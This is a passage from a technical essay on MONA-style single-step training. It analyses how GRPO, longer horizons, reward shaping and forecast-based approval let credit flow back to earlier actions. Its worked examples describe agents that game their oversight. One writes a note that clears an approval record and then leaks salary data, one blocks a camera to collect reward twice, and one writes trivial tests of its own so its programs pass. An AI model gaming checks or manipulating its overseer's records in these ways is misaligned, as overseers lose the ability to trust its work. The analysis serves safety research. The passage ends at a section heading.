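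This is consistent with the theorem, because the agent writes the note for the 1.5 it earns immediately, and clearing the record is a side effect. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects from their definition of a control incentive, so there may be no control incentive on a variable even if every optimal policy affects it in the same way. A developer could test whether clearing the record is only a side effect by raising the reward for sending a report from 3 to 300. Under exact single-step training, this would not change how often the agent writes notes when the record is Flagged, whether the notes earn 0 or 1.5. If notes became more common, some part of the training procedure would be giving them credit for the later reward.

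An agent that looks only one step ahead can follow a long-term strategy by accident, including a harmful one, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee against multi-step hacks. They construct a decision problem in which a one-step agent achieves the best possible return of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The one-step agent succeeds because the action with the best immediate reward happens to begin the best long-term path.

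They consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks. In the real world, they argue, long-term strategies that look good but have undesirable results are hard to find without planning. This is persuasive for a hack that needs twenty unusual actions in the right order, but less so for an approval record that one common action can clear. Overseers tend to approve of closing notes, summaries and corrections, and a designer who wants a flag to be removable is likely to let one of these remove it. The action that clears the record may then earn a high score anyway.

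Ordinary randomness can have the same effect when the note earns 0. Language-model agents usually choose their actions with some randomness, so training may make an action rare without eliminating it. If an agent writes a closing note in 2% of its steps while the record is Flagged, the chance that it writes at least one in 50 such steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Once the record is Clear, the agent sends the report, as it was trained to do in that state.

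### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested single-step training on an agent that creates part of its own evaluation. In their Test-driven Development experiment, each episode has two steps. The agent first reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should return. It then sees the problem and its own tests and writes the program. The tests play the same role as an approval record, because the agent's first action creates them and its second reward depends on them.

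A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, scored the tests. Each test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The score did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the program was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The reward for the tests had one-tenth the weight of the reward for the program.

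The agent was also a Gemini 1.5 Flash model. It could already solve most problems of this kind, so the researchers instructed it to act as a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. They used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Each problem had ten to twenty reliable tests, which the researchers held out from training to measure how good the programs really were.

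Both training methods used the same rewards. In ordinary RL, the reward for the program also reinforced the agent's tests. MONA split each episode into two single-step episodes before updating the model, so only the rater's score reinforced the tests. Across ten random seeds per method, ordinary RL had the higher average observed score, which includes performance on the agent's own tests, but its programs did much worse than MONA's on the held-out tests.

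Transcripts show how the difference developed. After 300 to 400 rounds of training, both agents were writing better programs. When the task was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary RL agent tested its program only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and single letters. By about 500 rounds, the ordinary RL agent was hacking openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent simply called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary RL agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

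This is good evidence that the path of credit matters, because the researchers changed nothing else. They also confirmed that both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so the MONA agents could have learned them. But the experiment does not show why the MONA agents wrote varied tests. Under the rater's instructions, ten copies of one trivial test earn full marks if the test is valid and correct. The first reward therefore did not favor varied tests, and trivial ones are probably easier to get right. The most likely explanation is that the model already tended to write reasonable tests and single-step training did not change that. A model that started out writing trivial tests might have kept writing them under the same rewards.

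Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether single-step training can remove bad behaviour an agent already has. In their Camera Dropbox environment, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera changes how the environment evaluates later actions, much like clearing a flag. In the data released with the MONA paper, Heath found that agents trained from scratch had a final hacking rate of 91.5% with ordinary RL and 0.0% with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch.

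Approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that does the job as intended, and every step carries a small penalty. A detour to block the camera delays the job, so its moves should score less than moves towards the hole. The immediate scores therefore pushed single-step training to remove the hack, as they do in the salary example when the closing note earns 0. In Test-driven Development, writing trivial tests doesn't lower the agent's score. Together, the two experiments suggest that single-step training reliably removes preparation for a hack when the preparation scores worse than the alternatives, but that the outcome depends on the agent's existing habits when it scores equally well.

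### Short-lived players and a long memory

Economists have studied a similar relationship between a player who remembers and opponents who do not look ahead. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) analyses games in which one player takes part in every round and faces a new opponent each time. Every player knows what happened in earlier rounds. Manea's lecture notes, *Reputation*, describe the short-run side as either a series of one-period players or a single very impatient player who chooses the best reply in every period. A single-step agent fits this description, with each step as a new short-lived player and the overseer as the long-lived player who keeps the record.

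Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate such games with the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. If the short-run player moves first in each round, cooperation can last, because the long-run player can punish cheating immediately and cares about later rounds. If both move at the same time, or the short-run player moves second, the short-run player cheats in every round, so the long-run player does too. Two long-run players can sustain cooperation in all three versions. The long-run player's memory is the same in each case, but a short-run player responds only to punishment within the same round.

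A low score for Tuesday's report cannot discourage a single-step agent from opening the salary files on Monday. The overseer can use the record to act on Tuesday, but any deterrent has to be part of Monday's score. Single-step training thus removes the incentive to keep a clean record, whether by behaving well or by cheating.

This can make the agent less useful. Suppose that, while the record is Clear, the agent can earn 4 points by opening the salary files for a minor request. Single-step training teaches it to do so, because sending an ordinary report earns only 3. If nine steps remain afterwards, the agent earns 9 points from ordinary work in those steps and finishes with 13. It would have earned 30 by sending ten harmless reports instead. Opening the files gains one point in that step but loses 18 over the next nine.

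In the online discussion of MONA, a reader compared this situation to an economic model of successive generations. Each generation maximises its own utility and may predict what the next will do, but does not value the next one's utility. The reader noted that generations can face a prisoners' dilemma with their successors, or may want to limit their successors' choices. MONA's designers replied that they hoped for little such conflict, since the overseer's approval should support long-term plans, but that a bad enough overseer could cause it. In the example, the overseer could lower the reward for opening the files to account for the reports the agent will no longer be able to send, but the current score would then include a forecast of later approval.

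The comparison has an important limit because the short-run players in the economic model are separate people, whereas every step of an agent's work comes from the same policy. Theorem 3.1 applies when training evaluates each action separately. A procedure that instead selects among whole policies by their total reward can favour a policy whose early steps help its later ones.

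## When later approval is credited to earlier actions

Counting even one later reward when reinforcing an action is enough to lose the protection of single-step training, even if the developer never selects among whole policies. The action can change the overseer's record, which can change the later reward, and that reward now affects how strongly the action is reinforced.

### The closing note over two steps

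In the closing-note example, an agent whose record is Flagged earns 1 for work, 0 for a note and −10 for a report, but a report sent after a note earns 3. Suppose training reinforces each action for its own reward plus γ times the next action's reward. The table lists the agent's two-step plans, except those that begin with a report, which earns −10.

| First action | Second action | Return | Return if γ = 0.9 |
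|---|---|---|---|
| closing note | report | 3γ | 2.7 |
| work | work | 1 + γ | 1.9 |
| work | closing note | 1 | 1 |
| closing note | work | γ | 0.9 |
| work | report | 1 − 10γ | −8 |

Only the first two plans can earn the highest return. The note followed by the report is better when 3γ > 1 + γ, that is, when γ > 1/2. Without discounting (γ = 1), it earns 3, while two steps of work earn 2. Training now reinforces the note because it makes the report possible, and the agent learns both steps of the leak.

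A longer horizon lowers the threshold for γ, because a single note lets every later report earn 3. If the horizon has no limit, a note followed by reports earns more than working at every step whenever γ is above 1/3. Over a 20-step episode without discounting, one note and 19 reports earn 57, while 20 steps of work earn 20.

A low discount factor is a weak safeguard, because a large enough reward outweighs it. If a report earns *R* when the record is Clear, the two-step threshold is 1/(*R* − 1). Raising *R* from 3 to 300 has no effect under exact single-step training, but in the two-step case it lowers the threshold from 1/2 to about 0.003. Setting γ to 0.1 to make a two-step agent nearly myopic removes the incentive to clear the record only if a report earns less than 11.

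Credit from later steps also restores the deterrent that single-step training removes. In the earlier example, opening the files for a minor request earned 4 and an ordinary report earned 3. Over two steps, opening the files and then working earns 4 + γ, while two reports earn 3 + 3γ, so the agent leaves the files alone once γ is above 1/2. The closing note weakens this deterrent. Over ten undiscounted steps, an agent that opens the files earns 17 points less than one that only writes reports if the record stays Flagged, but only 2 points less if it writes the note immediately afterwards.

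### Horizons between one step and the whole episode

Farquhar and colleagues describe a middle setting called *M*-step myopia. Let *I* be the immediate reward at a step and *A* the overseer's approval. At step *i*, the agent maximises the expected value of

*I*<sub>i</sub> + γ*I*<sub>i+1</sub> + … + γ<sup>M</sup>*I*<sub>i+M</sub> + *A*<sub>i+M+1</sub>

Discounting shrinks distant rewards gradually, while *M*-step myopia gives nearby rewards nearly full weight and drops everything past the horizon. As written, the formula adds up *M* + 1 immediate rewards, but the paper's experiments count differently, so that *M* = 1 is single-step training and an *M* equal to the episode length is ordinary RL. Heath writes the objective as a discounted sum of *h* approvals, starting with the current one. The table above calculates this sum for *h* = 2.

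The two versions count different numbers of approvals, but either can give the agent a reason to manage its record. The first formula counts approval only once, at the end of the window. If that approval depends on the record, any action in the window that can change the record can also affect the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues also warn that rewards past the horizon still have some influence when *M* is greater than 1. Suppose each action gets credit for its own reward and the next day's. Monday's action then gets credit for Tuesday's reward, which depends on what the agent does on Tuesday. Training has shaped Tuesday's behaviour partly through Wednesday's reward. If Wednesday's reward for a report rises, the agent may spend Tuesday on a closing note, which earns 0, instead of work, which earns 1. The credit for Monday's action then falls by 1 (before discounting), although Wednesday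 lies outside Monday's window. Farquhar and colleagues say such effects are hard to predict, but expect them to be more benign than those of optimising directly for the distant rewards.

With a horizon of just two steps, the agent already has an incentive to influence the next score, and history-dependent approval makes it harder to tell exactly where that incentive stops. A developer therefore cannot treat training with a horizon of two or three steps as single-step training with slightly more foresight.

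### Camera Dropbox at different horizons

In the Camera Dropbox gridworld, blocking the camera is like the closing note, since it earns nothing by itself but makes a second reward possible. The board has 4 × 4 squares, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. Step penalties total at most 0.5, which is less than the reward for the second box, so an agent that counts reward over the whole episode gains by blocking the camera whenever it has time to push in both boxes.

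Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon from one step to the whole episode. They used value iteration, which finds the best action in every state by working backwards from the end of the planning window. To represent the overseer's foresight, they calculated how much reward a well-behaved policy could still expect from each state, and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

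With exact approval, the single-step agent pushed in one box as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task, and doing it well required a longer horizon. Even under heavy noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance without hacking. The researchers could identify that horizon because they could see which agents had blocked the camera. A developer who cannot recognise the hack cannot identify the horizon this way, and will be tempted to keep raising it as long as measured performance improves.

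Poor approval can be worse for safety than no approval. Agents trained without approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they hacked less than agents trained with very noisy approval. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost the value of a box.

A further experiment made the hack harder by replacing the two solid boxes with four semi-translucent ones, so that blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes depending on the version. When the hack required more boxes, agents found it worthwhile only at longer horizons. Likewise, if clearing the record in the salary example took four closing notes instead of one, the leak would not beat ordinary work until the horizon reached seven steps, when four notes and three reports would earn 9, against 7 for ordinary work. Developers will not usually know how long the shortest hack is, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative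 estimate. If a single routine message can clear the record, the only conservative horizon is one step.

The value-iteration agents were lookup tables, but the result also holds for neural networks, which Farquhar and colleagues trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. Heath's hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary RL and 0.0% for MONA come from these runs, where the rates of intended behaviour were 7.7% and 99.9%, respectively. The runs tested only horizons of one step and the whole episode, and none in between.

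Camera Dropbox is good evidence that a longer horizon can create an incentive to tamper with oversight, because the researchers could change the horizon without changing the rewards. It is weaker evidence about memory, because the agent interferes with a sensor's current input, and the simulated overseer scores the current board without using any record of how the agent reached it.

The general trend also has exceptions, such as the decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. The rewards could be, for example, 1, −10 and 100 along the first path, and −1, 10 and −100 along the second. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. An agent that looks three steps ahead compares 91 with −91 and takes the first.

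This example shows that adding a step to the horizon is not guaranteed to bring more reward or more hacking. A developer who tests horizons of one and five steps cannot assume that the results for three steps will fall between them. But the example contains no reward hacking, and it gives no reason to think that longer horizons usually lower the return. An agent that optimises perfectly over the whole episode still earns at least as much as any agent with a shorter horizon. The example also does not weaken the argument about records, because a two-step agent can still influence its next reward, whether or not doing so increases its total return.

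### One advantage for the whole trajectory

Developers often pass credit across steps without ever choosing a horizon. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, has the agent attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt one reward, *R*. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

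The algorithm then scales the update for every step of that attempt by this one number. *ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) derives this from GRPO's update rule for the case where a model learns from its own latest attempts.

Suppose two attempts both start from a Flagged record, and the reward for each attempt is the sum of its approval scores.

| Attempt | First step | Second step | Total | Total minus mean |
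|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | closing note, 0 | report, 3 | 3 | +0.5 |
| No leak | work, 1 | work, 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

The closing note gets +0.5 although its own approval was 0, and the first step of work gets −0.5 although its approval was 1. Training therefore reinforces the note even though the overseer preferred the work. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, turns these numbers into +1 and −1. In a group of two, this scaling gives +1 and −1 for any difference in total reward, however small. If the report earned 2.01 instead of 3, the note would still receive an advantage of +1. This example also has no discount factor to reduce the credit the note gets for the report.

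With a shared advantage, an action can gain from later approval that it did not help produce. Ding and colleagues examined a small language model's successful attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and at shopping tasks on WebShop, a simulated website. They labelled an action unreasonable if it matched no valid move in a map of the task built from earlier successes. Such actions made up 41.6% of the steps in successful ALFWorld attempts and 39.6% in WebShop, and GRPO reinforced them along with the rest. In one ALFWorld case, adding four unreasonable steps to the agent's history lowered its success rate over 50 continuations from 82% to 58%, although the state of the simulated house was the same.

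The proposed remedy, ProAS, stops reinforcing unreasonable steps in successful attempts. In failed attempts, it penalises a step more heavily the more unproductive steps follow it. This raised success rates by up to 16.7 percentage points, but it would not protect an approval record. A closing note is a valid move, so it would keep its share of the credit for a successful leak. The heavier penalties for early steps also depend on what happened later, which single-step training excludes.

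### Comparing actions from the same state

A developer can keep GRPO's group comparison without passing credit back to earlier actions by comparing single actions instead of whole attempts. In the two attempts above, both first steps start from a Flagged record. The note scores 0 and work scores 1, so their mean is 0.5. The note's advantage is therefore −0.5 and work's is +0.5, so training now favors the action the overseer prefers.

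The comparison has to be between actions taken from the same state as well as at the same step number. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) criticises a version of GRPO that matches actions across attempts by step number alone, because the attempts have usually reached different states after the first step. In the salary example, the second steps are a report with a Clear record, which scores 3, and work with a Flagged record, which scores 1. Their mean is 2, so work gets an advantage of −1, although it is the best action available to an agent whose record is Flagged. This is a training error, but it is not the multi-step incentive, because no later reward has reached an earlier action. History-dependent approval makes the error more likely, because two attempts that look identical in every other way may have different records.

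The accurate alternative is to sample several actions from every state the agent reaches. With eight attempts of 20 steps each, this requires seven extra actions at each of 160 states, or 1,120 more samples. Yao and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive for long tasks. It should take fewer resources under single-step training, because the overseer can score each extra action as a proposal without anyone continuing the task from there.

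The paper's own method, GRAFT, avoids the extra sampling by merging matching states from different attempts into one graph. It works backwards from the final outcomes to estimate the value of each state. An action's advantage is then the discounted value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the state where it was taken. The standard formula also adds any reward the action itself earns.

Applied to the two salary attempts without discounting, the standard formula gives all the credit for the leak to the closing note, the action that cleared the record. Before the second step, a Clear record is worth 3 and a Flagged record is worth 1. The starting state is worth 2.5, the average of the two totals. The closing note therefore gets 0 + 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, while the report gets 3 − 3 = 0. This calculation is more accurate than GRPO's, which spreads the credit over both steps of the leak.

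Better credit assignment therefore can't replace a short horizon. Researchers usually want to find the early action that made a later success possible, because that helps an agent learn long tasks. But if that success depends on a manipulated record, the same methods identify the manipulation and reinforce it.

### What happens to scores for single steps

Many recent training methods use a judge that scores every step. This looks like the supervision MONA needs, but several of these methods combine the scores before they update the agent. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their judge gives each attempt an overall score and sorts every step into one of nine classes, which a human-written rubric converts into step scores. The reward for an attempt is

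overall score + 2 × (mean of the step scores)

GRPO then turns this reward into one advantage for every step. If the two salary attempts had equal overall scores, the second term would add 3 for the leak and 2 for ordinary work, so the note would again score higher. The judge also receives a summary of the whole attempt before it classifies any step. Its score for an early action can therefore depend on what happened afterwards, which MONA does not allow.

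The step scores improved the agents. In one set of presentation-editing tasks, adding them raised success on test tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own score on top of the shared reward. Success rose in two of six comparisons and fell in four, with changes ranging from −10.0 to +10.3 percentage points. Every step still received the shared reward, so this doesn't test single-step training. But it suggests why developers might settle for one shared advantage, which is simpler and performed about as well or better on average.

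Combining scores can also reward an agent for changing the number of steps. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems. A second model judged each step and the final answer. In one version, the fraction of steps judged correct made up 40% of the reward, and the judgment of the final answer made up the other 60%. The language model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 steps later, with ordinary additions spread over several lines.

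If one of a model's four steps is wrong, the fraction correct is 0.75. Adding 16 trivial but correct steps raises it to 0.95, which adds 0.08 to the reward without fixing the error. An agent could raise its average approval in the same way, by surrounding one suspicious action with many harmless ones. Single-step training would remove the benefit of diluting an old error, but it might not stop the padding if the overseer gives full marks to every trivial step, because each step would still earn a high score on its own.

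Rahman and colleagues saw the opposite behaviour when they divided each step's score by the number of steps and credited every step with the scores of the steps after it. The model put its entire solution into a single step, because a one-step solution earned the full score if that step was correct. Under MONA, an agent that can decide where its steps begin and end could turn a multi-step hack into a single-step one.

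Their most accurate model came from a rule that reinforces a step only if the judge approves of both the step and the final answer. In a failed attempt, the rule penalises only the steps that the judge marked as wrong. This prevents a good outcome from reinforcing a step that the overseer rejected. But a closing note that the overseer considers acceptable would still receive the attempt's full advantage. The rule also led to padding when there was no penalty on the number of steps.

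### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of passing step scores back through a solution to a mathematics problem. In the usual method, each step gets credit for the sum of its own score and all later ones. In the alternative, PURE, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and later steps get nothing.

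Training with summed credit collapsed almost immediately. In one example, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking, which scored well, followed by six solution steps that contained errors. Summed credit made the thinking more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model could learn to think without solving the problem. The lowest-score method made every step in the failed solution less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error. Across three base models, it performed about as well as training on verified answers and needed 30% as many training steps.

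This experiment changes how training combines the scores but keeps the same judge, so it is strong evidence that the method of combining them matters. It does not show that credit from later steps caused the whole problem, because the thinking steps scored well on their own and single-step training might have reinforced them too.

The lowest-score method also protects the record in the closing-note example, because the note's own score of 0 is the lowest in its attempt. The method fails when the agent can avoid a low later score by choosing a different first action. Suppose the overseer gives 0.8 for opening the salary files through the proper system, which leaves a log entry, and then 0.1 for sending the report. If the agent instead copies the same figures from an unlogged spreadsheet, the overseer finds this a little careless and gives it 0.6, but then gives the report 0.9. The next table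 shows the credit each method assigns to the first action.

| Credit for the first action | Closing note | Ordinary work | Unlogged copy | Logged access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score only | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum of its own and later scores | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Lowest score from that step on | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Taking the lowest score removes the incentive to set up an unusually high score later, but leaves the incentive to prevent a low one. An approval record mainly lowers the scores of suspicious actions, so the remaining incentive is the one that encourages an agent to keep its record clean by evasion. The logged access scores highest only in the first row.

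### How common this is

No reliable figure exists for the share of current methods that pass credit across steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Fifty-six propose methods that directly change how training distributes credit for an outcome among an agent's actions. But Zhang selected papers on this topic, so the survey doesn't measure how often developers use such methods. Its more detailed statistics cover 42 of the papers, which Zhang says are not a random sample.

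The survey reports that agents commonly take between 10 and more than 100 turns on a task. In one software engineering set-up they averaged about 64, and GRPO would apply the same advantage to all 64 turns. The survey treats this as inefficient, because a mistake on the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of good actions after it. Most of the research it describes therefore tries to trace outcomes to earlier actions more precisely.

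A developer who wants single-step training has to check the update rule. One direct check is to change the approval for the last step of a recorded attempt and recalculate the first step's advantage. Under exact single-step training, that advantage stays the same.

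## When approval includes a forecast of later approval

A training set-up can pass this check and still reinforce the closing note. The check changes only the last step's approval, and the first step's approval may already include a prediction of later approval. MONA relies on predictions for its foresight. If the overseer judges an action's prospects by the scores it expects to give later, the agent has a reason to manage the record even with a horizon of one step.

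### Adding the next score to the current one

Suppose the record is Flagged, and the overseer gives each action its usual approval plus the highest approval the agent could earn at the next step.

| Action | Usual approval | Record afterwards | Best approval available next | Score with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closing note | 0 | Clear | 3 | 3 |
| ordinary work | 1 | Flagged | 1 | 2 |
| report | −10 | Flagged | 1 | −9 |

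Training now reinforces the note because it has the highest immediate score. The record becomes Clear, and at the next step a report scores 3 + 3 = 6, while work scores 1 + 3 = 4. The agent leaks the salary figures, although the training algorithm never passes a later reward back to an earlier action. The scores of 3 and 2 equal the undiscounted two-step returns, but here the overseer adds the two steps together.

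Another overseer could look just as far ahead but notice that the note leaves the salary figures in the agent's transcript. A report sent afterwards would still leak them, so the best next action is still work, worth 1. The note then scores 0 + 1 = 1 and work scores 1 + 1 = 2, so training reinforces work instead of the note. This overseer adds 1 for the note because they are forecasting what the next action will do to the company, while an overseer who adds 3 is forecasting the score that the reset rule will produce.

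An overseer may also be unsure whether the note dealt with the figures. If the overseer assigns probability *p* to the next report being safe, the expected value of that report is 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 13*p* − 10. The note beats work only if this is more than 2, so *p* must be above 12/13, or about 92%. Few careful overseers would be that confident, but the agent now gains by writing a note that makes them that confident.

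Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper allows for this. It gives a single-step agent a control incentive on the approval for its current step, and a forecast that reads the updated record completes a path to that approval:

*a*ᵢ → *m*ᵢ₊₁ → approval for step *i*

The theorem still rules out a control incentive on the next step's actual reward. The agent gains from the overseer's forecast, and keeps that gain even if the forecast is wrong. The earlier test for a side effect, raising the reward for a report from 3 to 300, would expose the problem if the forecast took the change into account, because the note's own score would also rise from 3 to 300.

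### Shaping rewards on the record's states

Farquhar and colleagues describe non-myopic approval as a kind of reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide an agent towards useful steps. The best-known form, potential-based reward shaping, gives every state a number called its potential, written Φ. Each step then earns an extra

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. However, this result does not make the bonus a safe way to add foresight to approval in single-step training.

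In the salary example, a natural choice is to set each record's potential to the best approval available from it, which is 3 for Clear and 1 for Flagged. With γ = 1 in the bonus, the note scores 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 and work scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the single-step agent switches from work to the note. Subtracting the current potential lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking is the same as with the forecast above.

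Under ordinary RL, the bonuses cancel over a whole episode because each step adds the potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts it. If the potential is 0 once the episode ends, the only net change to the return is that the starting potential is subtracted. In a two-step episode, the return from the leak (a note and a report) falls from 3 to 2, and the return from two steps of work falls from 2 to 1, so the leak still earns one point more. Shaping has therefore preserved the leak as ordinary RL's best policy, and the single-step agent now learns it too.

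Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) write in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the guarantee does not cover individual steps. They trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava, and touching the lava ended the episode. One potential they used was based on straight-line distance to the goal, and rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The theory also requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. Halfway across, a step into the lava therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

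The discounted bonuses add up to the same total over an episode whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so dying is never the best policy. An agent trained only on the current step's reward would walk into the lava. This potential more than doubled lava deaths early in training for Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents, even though they had a long horizon, with a discount factor of 0.99.

The theorem requires the bonus to use the same γ as the training. Exact single-step training uses γ = 0, which reduces the bonus to −Φ(current state). This value is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. A potential-based bonus can give a single-step agent foresight only if it uses a larger γ than the training does, and then the theorem no longer applies.

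*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem's guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history of states, which would include a transcript. Like the original theorem, this result concerns returns over many steps, so it does not directly cover a myopic agent trained by an overseer with a memory. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee also assumes a potential that stays fixed during training.

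Researchers already use the states of reward machines to shape rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues and *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) treat the machine as a small decision problem, calculate how much future reward each state is worth, and derive shaping potentials from those values. This works well if the machine's states mark the stages of a job, because the agent then earns a bonus for each stage it completes.

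If the machine is an approval record, the same method rewards the agent for reaching a record that offers higher scores. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, a Clear record is worth 30 if the agent reports at every step. A Flagged record is worth 27 if the agent writes one note and then reports at every step. If the potentials equal these values, then from a Flagged record the note scores 0 + 27 − 27 = 0 and work scores 1 + 24.3 − 27 = −1.7, so single-step training again favours the note.

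Parac and colleagues handle unreliable event detectors with a version in which the potential depends on the estimated probability of each machine state. If applied to an approval record, it would also reward the agent for actions that only made the overseer more confident that the record was clean.

### What ideal foresight recovers

Similarly, under MONA's ideal-foresight theorem, a single-step agent is optimal if approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn. Each action's score is then its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, and choosing the highest-scoring action in every state is the standard condition for an optimal policy.

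"Optimal" here refers to the base reward, the task's reward before the overseer adds any approval. If the base reward allows a hack, ideal foresight leads the agent to that hack. For example, if the base reward uses the salary example's original scores and 20 steps remain, an agent that writes a note now can earn 57 from the 19 reports that follow. If it works for one step instead, its best continuation is a note and 18 reports, which earn 54. The note therefore scores 0 + 57 = 57, and work scores 1 + 54 = 55.

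A less obvious problem arises with Farquhar and colleagues' companion theorem, which concerns approval based on an expert's future reward. Imagine an honest expert who works while the record is Flagged, sends reports while it is Clear, and would never write a note to get around the rule. Starting from a Flagged record, this expert earns 20 over 20 steps. Over the last 19 steps, the expert would earn 57 if the record were Clear and 19 if it were still Flagged. Approval calculated from these figures is 57 for the note and 20 for work.

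The agent learns to write the note and outperforms the expert, as the theorem allows, by carrying out a leak the expert would never have started. An overseer who forecasts honest behaviour can still teach the agent a hack if the forecast includes rewards made available by a manipulated record.

The Camera Dropbox experiments avoided this problem because the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted. They calculated approval from a policy optimal for an intended reward, which gave +1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. The ideal-foresight theorem implies that the single-step agent would have learned to block the camera if they had instead used the optimal policy for the reward the agent observed. The 0.0% hacking rate therefore depended on the content of the approval as well as on the short horizon.

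### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Later scores can enter all six, though in different ways.

In the safest construction, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of actions that would help. This approval depends on later scores if the overseer measures help by the approval they would expect to collect, as the honest expert did, but not if "help" means getting the company's work done properly. This construction also limits the agent most, because the agent gets no approval for preparing a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out.

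The overseer can instead predict how useful an action will be by imagining what the agent will do next, without watching it. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to often be the right choice, since judging a plan is easier than producing one. An overseer who assumes that any report sent under a Clear record is harmless will see the closing note as useful, because it lets the agent continue sending reports. The overseer's trust in the record brings a forecast of the score into the approval, even though nobody in this case sets out to make one.

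Third, the overseer can delegate the prediction to a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. This lets the agent use strategies that the overseer couldn't evaluate alone, but the predictor may serve a different aim from the overseer's. In the Loan Applications experiment described below, traders might notice that an agent had hidden an applicant's nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the hidden information. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable.

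In the remaining constructions, the overseer can finish the task in a simulator or in the real environment, and base approval on the reward they get. After a closing note, the overseer would find a Clear record, send a report in good faith and receive a reward of 3. These constructions protect against hacks the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but not against hacks the overseer might complete unknowingly, and the agent gains by nudging the overseer towards those.

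If the agent finishes the task in the simulator instead, a perfect simulator gives much the same incentives as ordinary RL. An imperfect one removes the incentive to exploit anything it leaves out, so a designer could leave things out deliberately. For example, if closing notes never clear the record in the simulator, the best next score is 1 after either action, so the note scores 1 and work scores 2.

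The most extreme case on the list recreates ordinary RL from the real trajectory's rewards. The actual later scores then count in full, and the note receives all the credit a longer horizon would give it.

MONA's designers have described prediction markets in different ways. When they announced the method, they said approval could depend on a prediction market, among other things. The paper also lists markets among the more laborious ways to produce approval, but its discussion of the six constructions adds the warning about traders. Three months later, the designers wrote that an overseer must not use a highly accurate predictor of the future, such as a prediction market, and then rate the predicted outcome, because this would bring back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

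The later position is more consistent, because a perfect market in future reward would supply exactly the approval that the ideal-foresight theorem assumes. The danger also depends on what the traders bet on. If they bet on the agent's total approval for the week, the price will rise after a closing note, since they expect the overseer to approve the reports that follow. If they bet on whether an audit will find salary data outside the company, the note gives them no reason for optimism unless they expect the audit to miss the leak. In both cases the overseer scores the action before anyone has observed its outcome, so a ban on using observed outcomes would allow both the safe market and the unsafe one.

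### Loan decisions and a frozen reader

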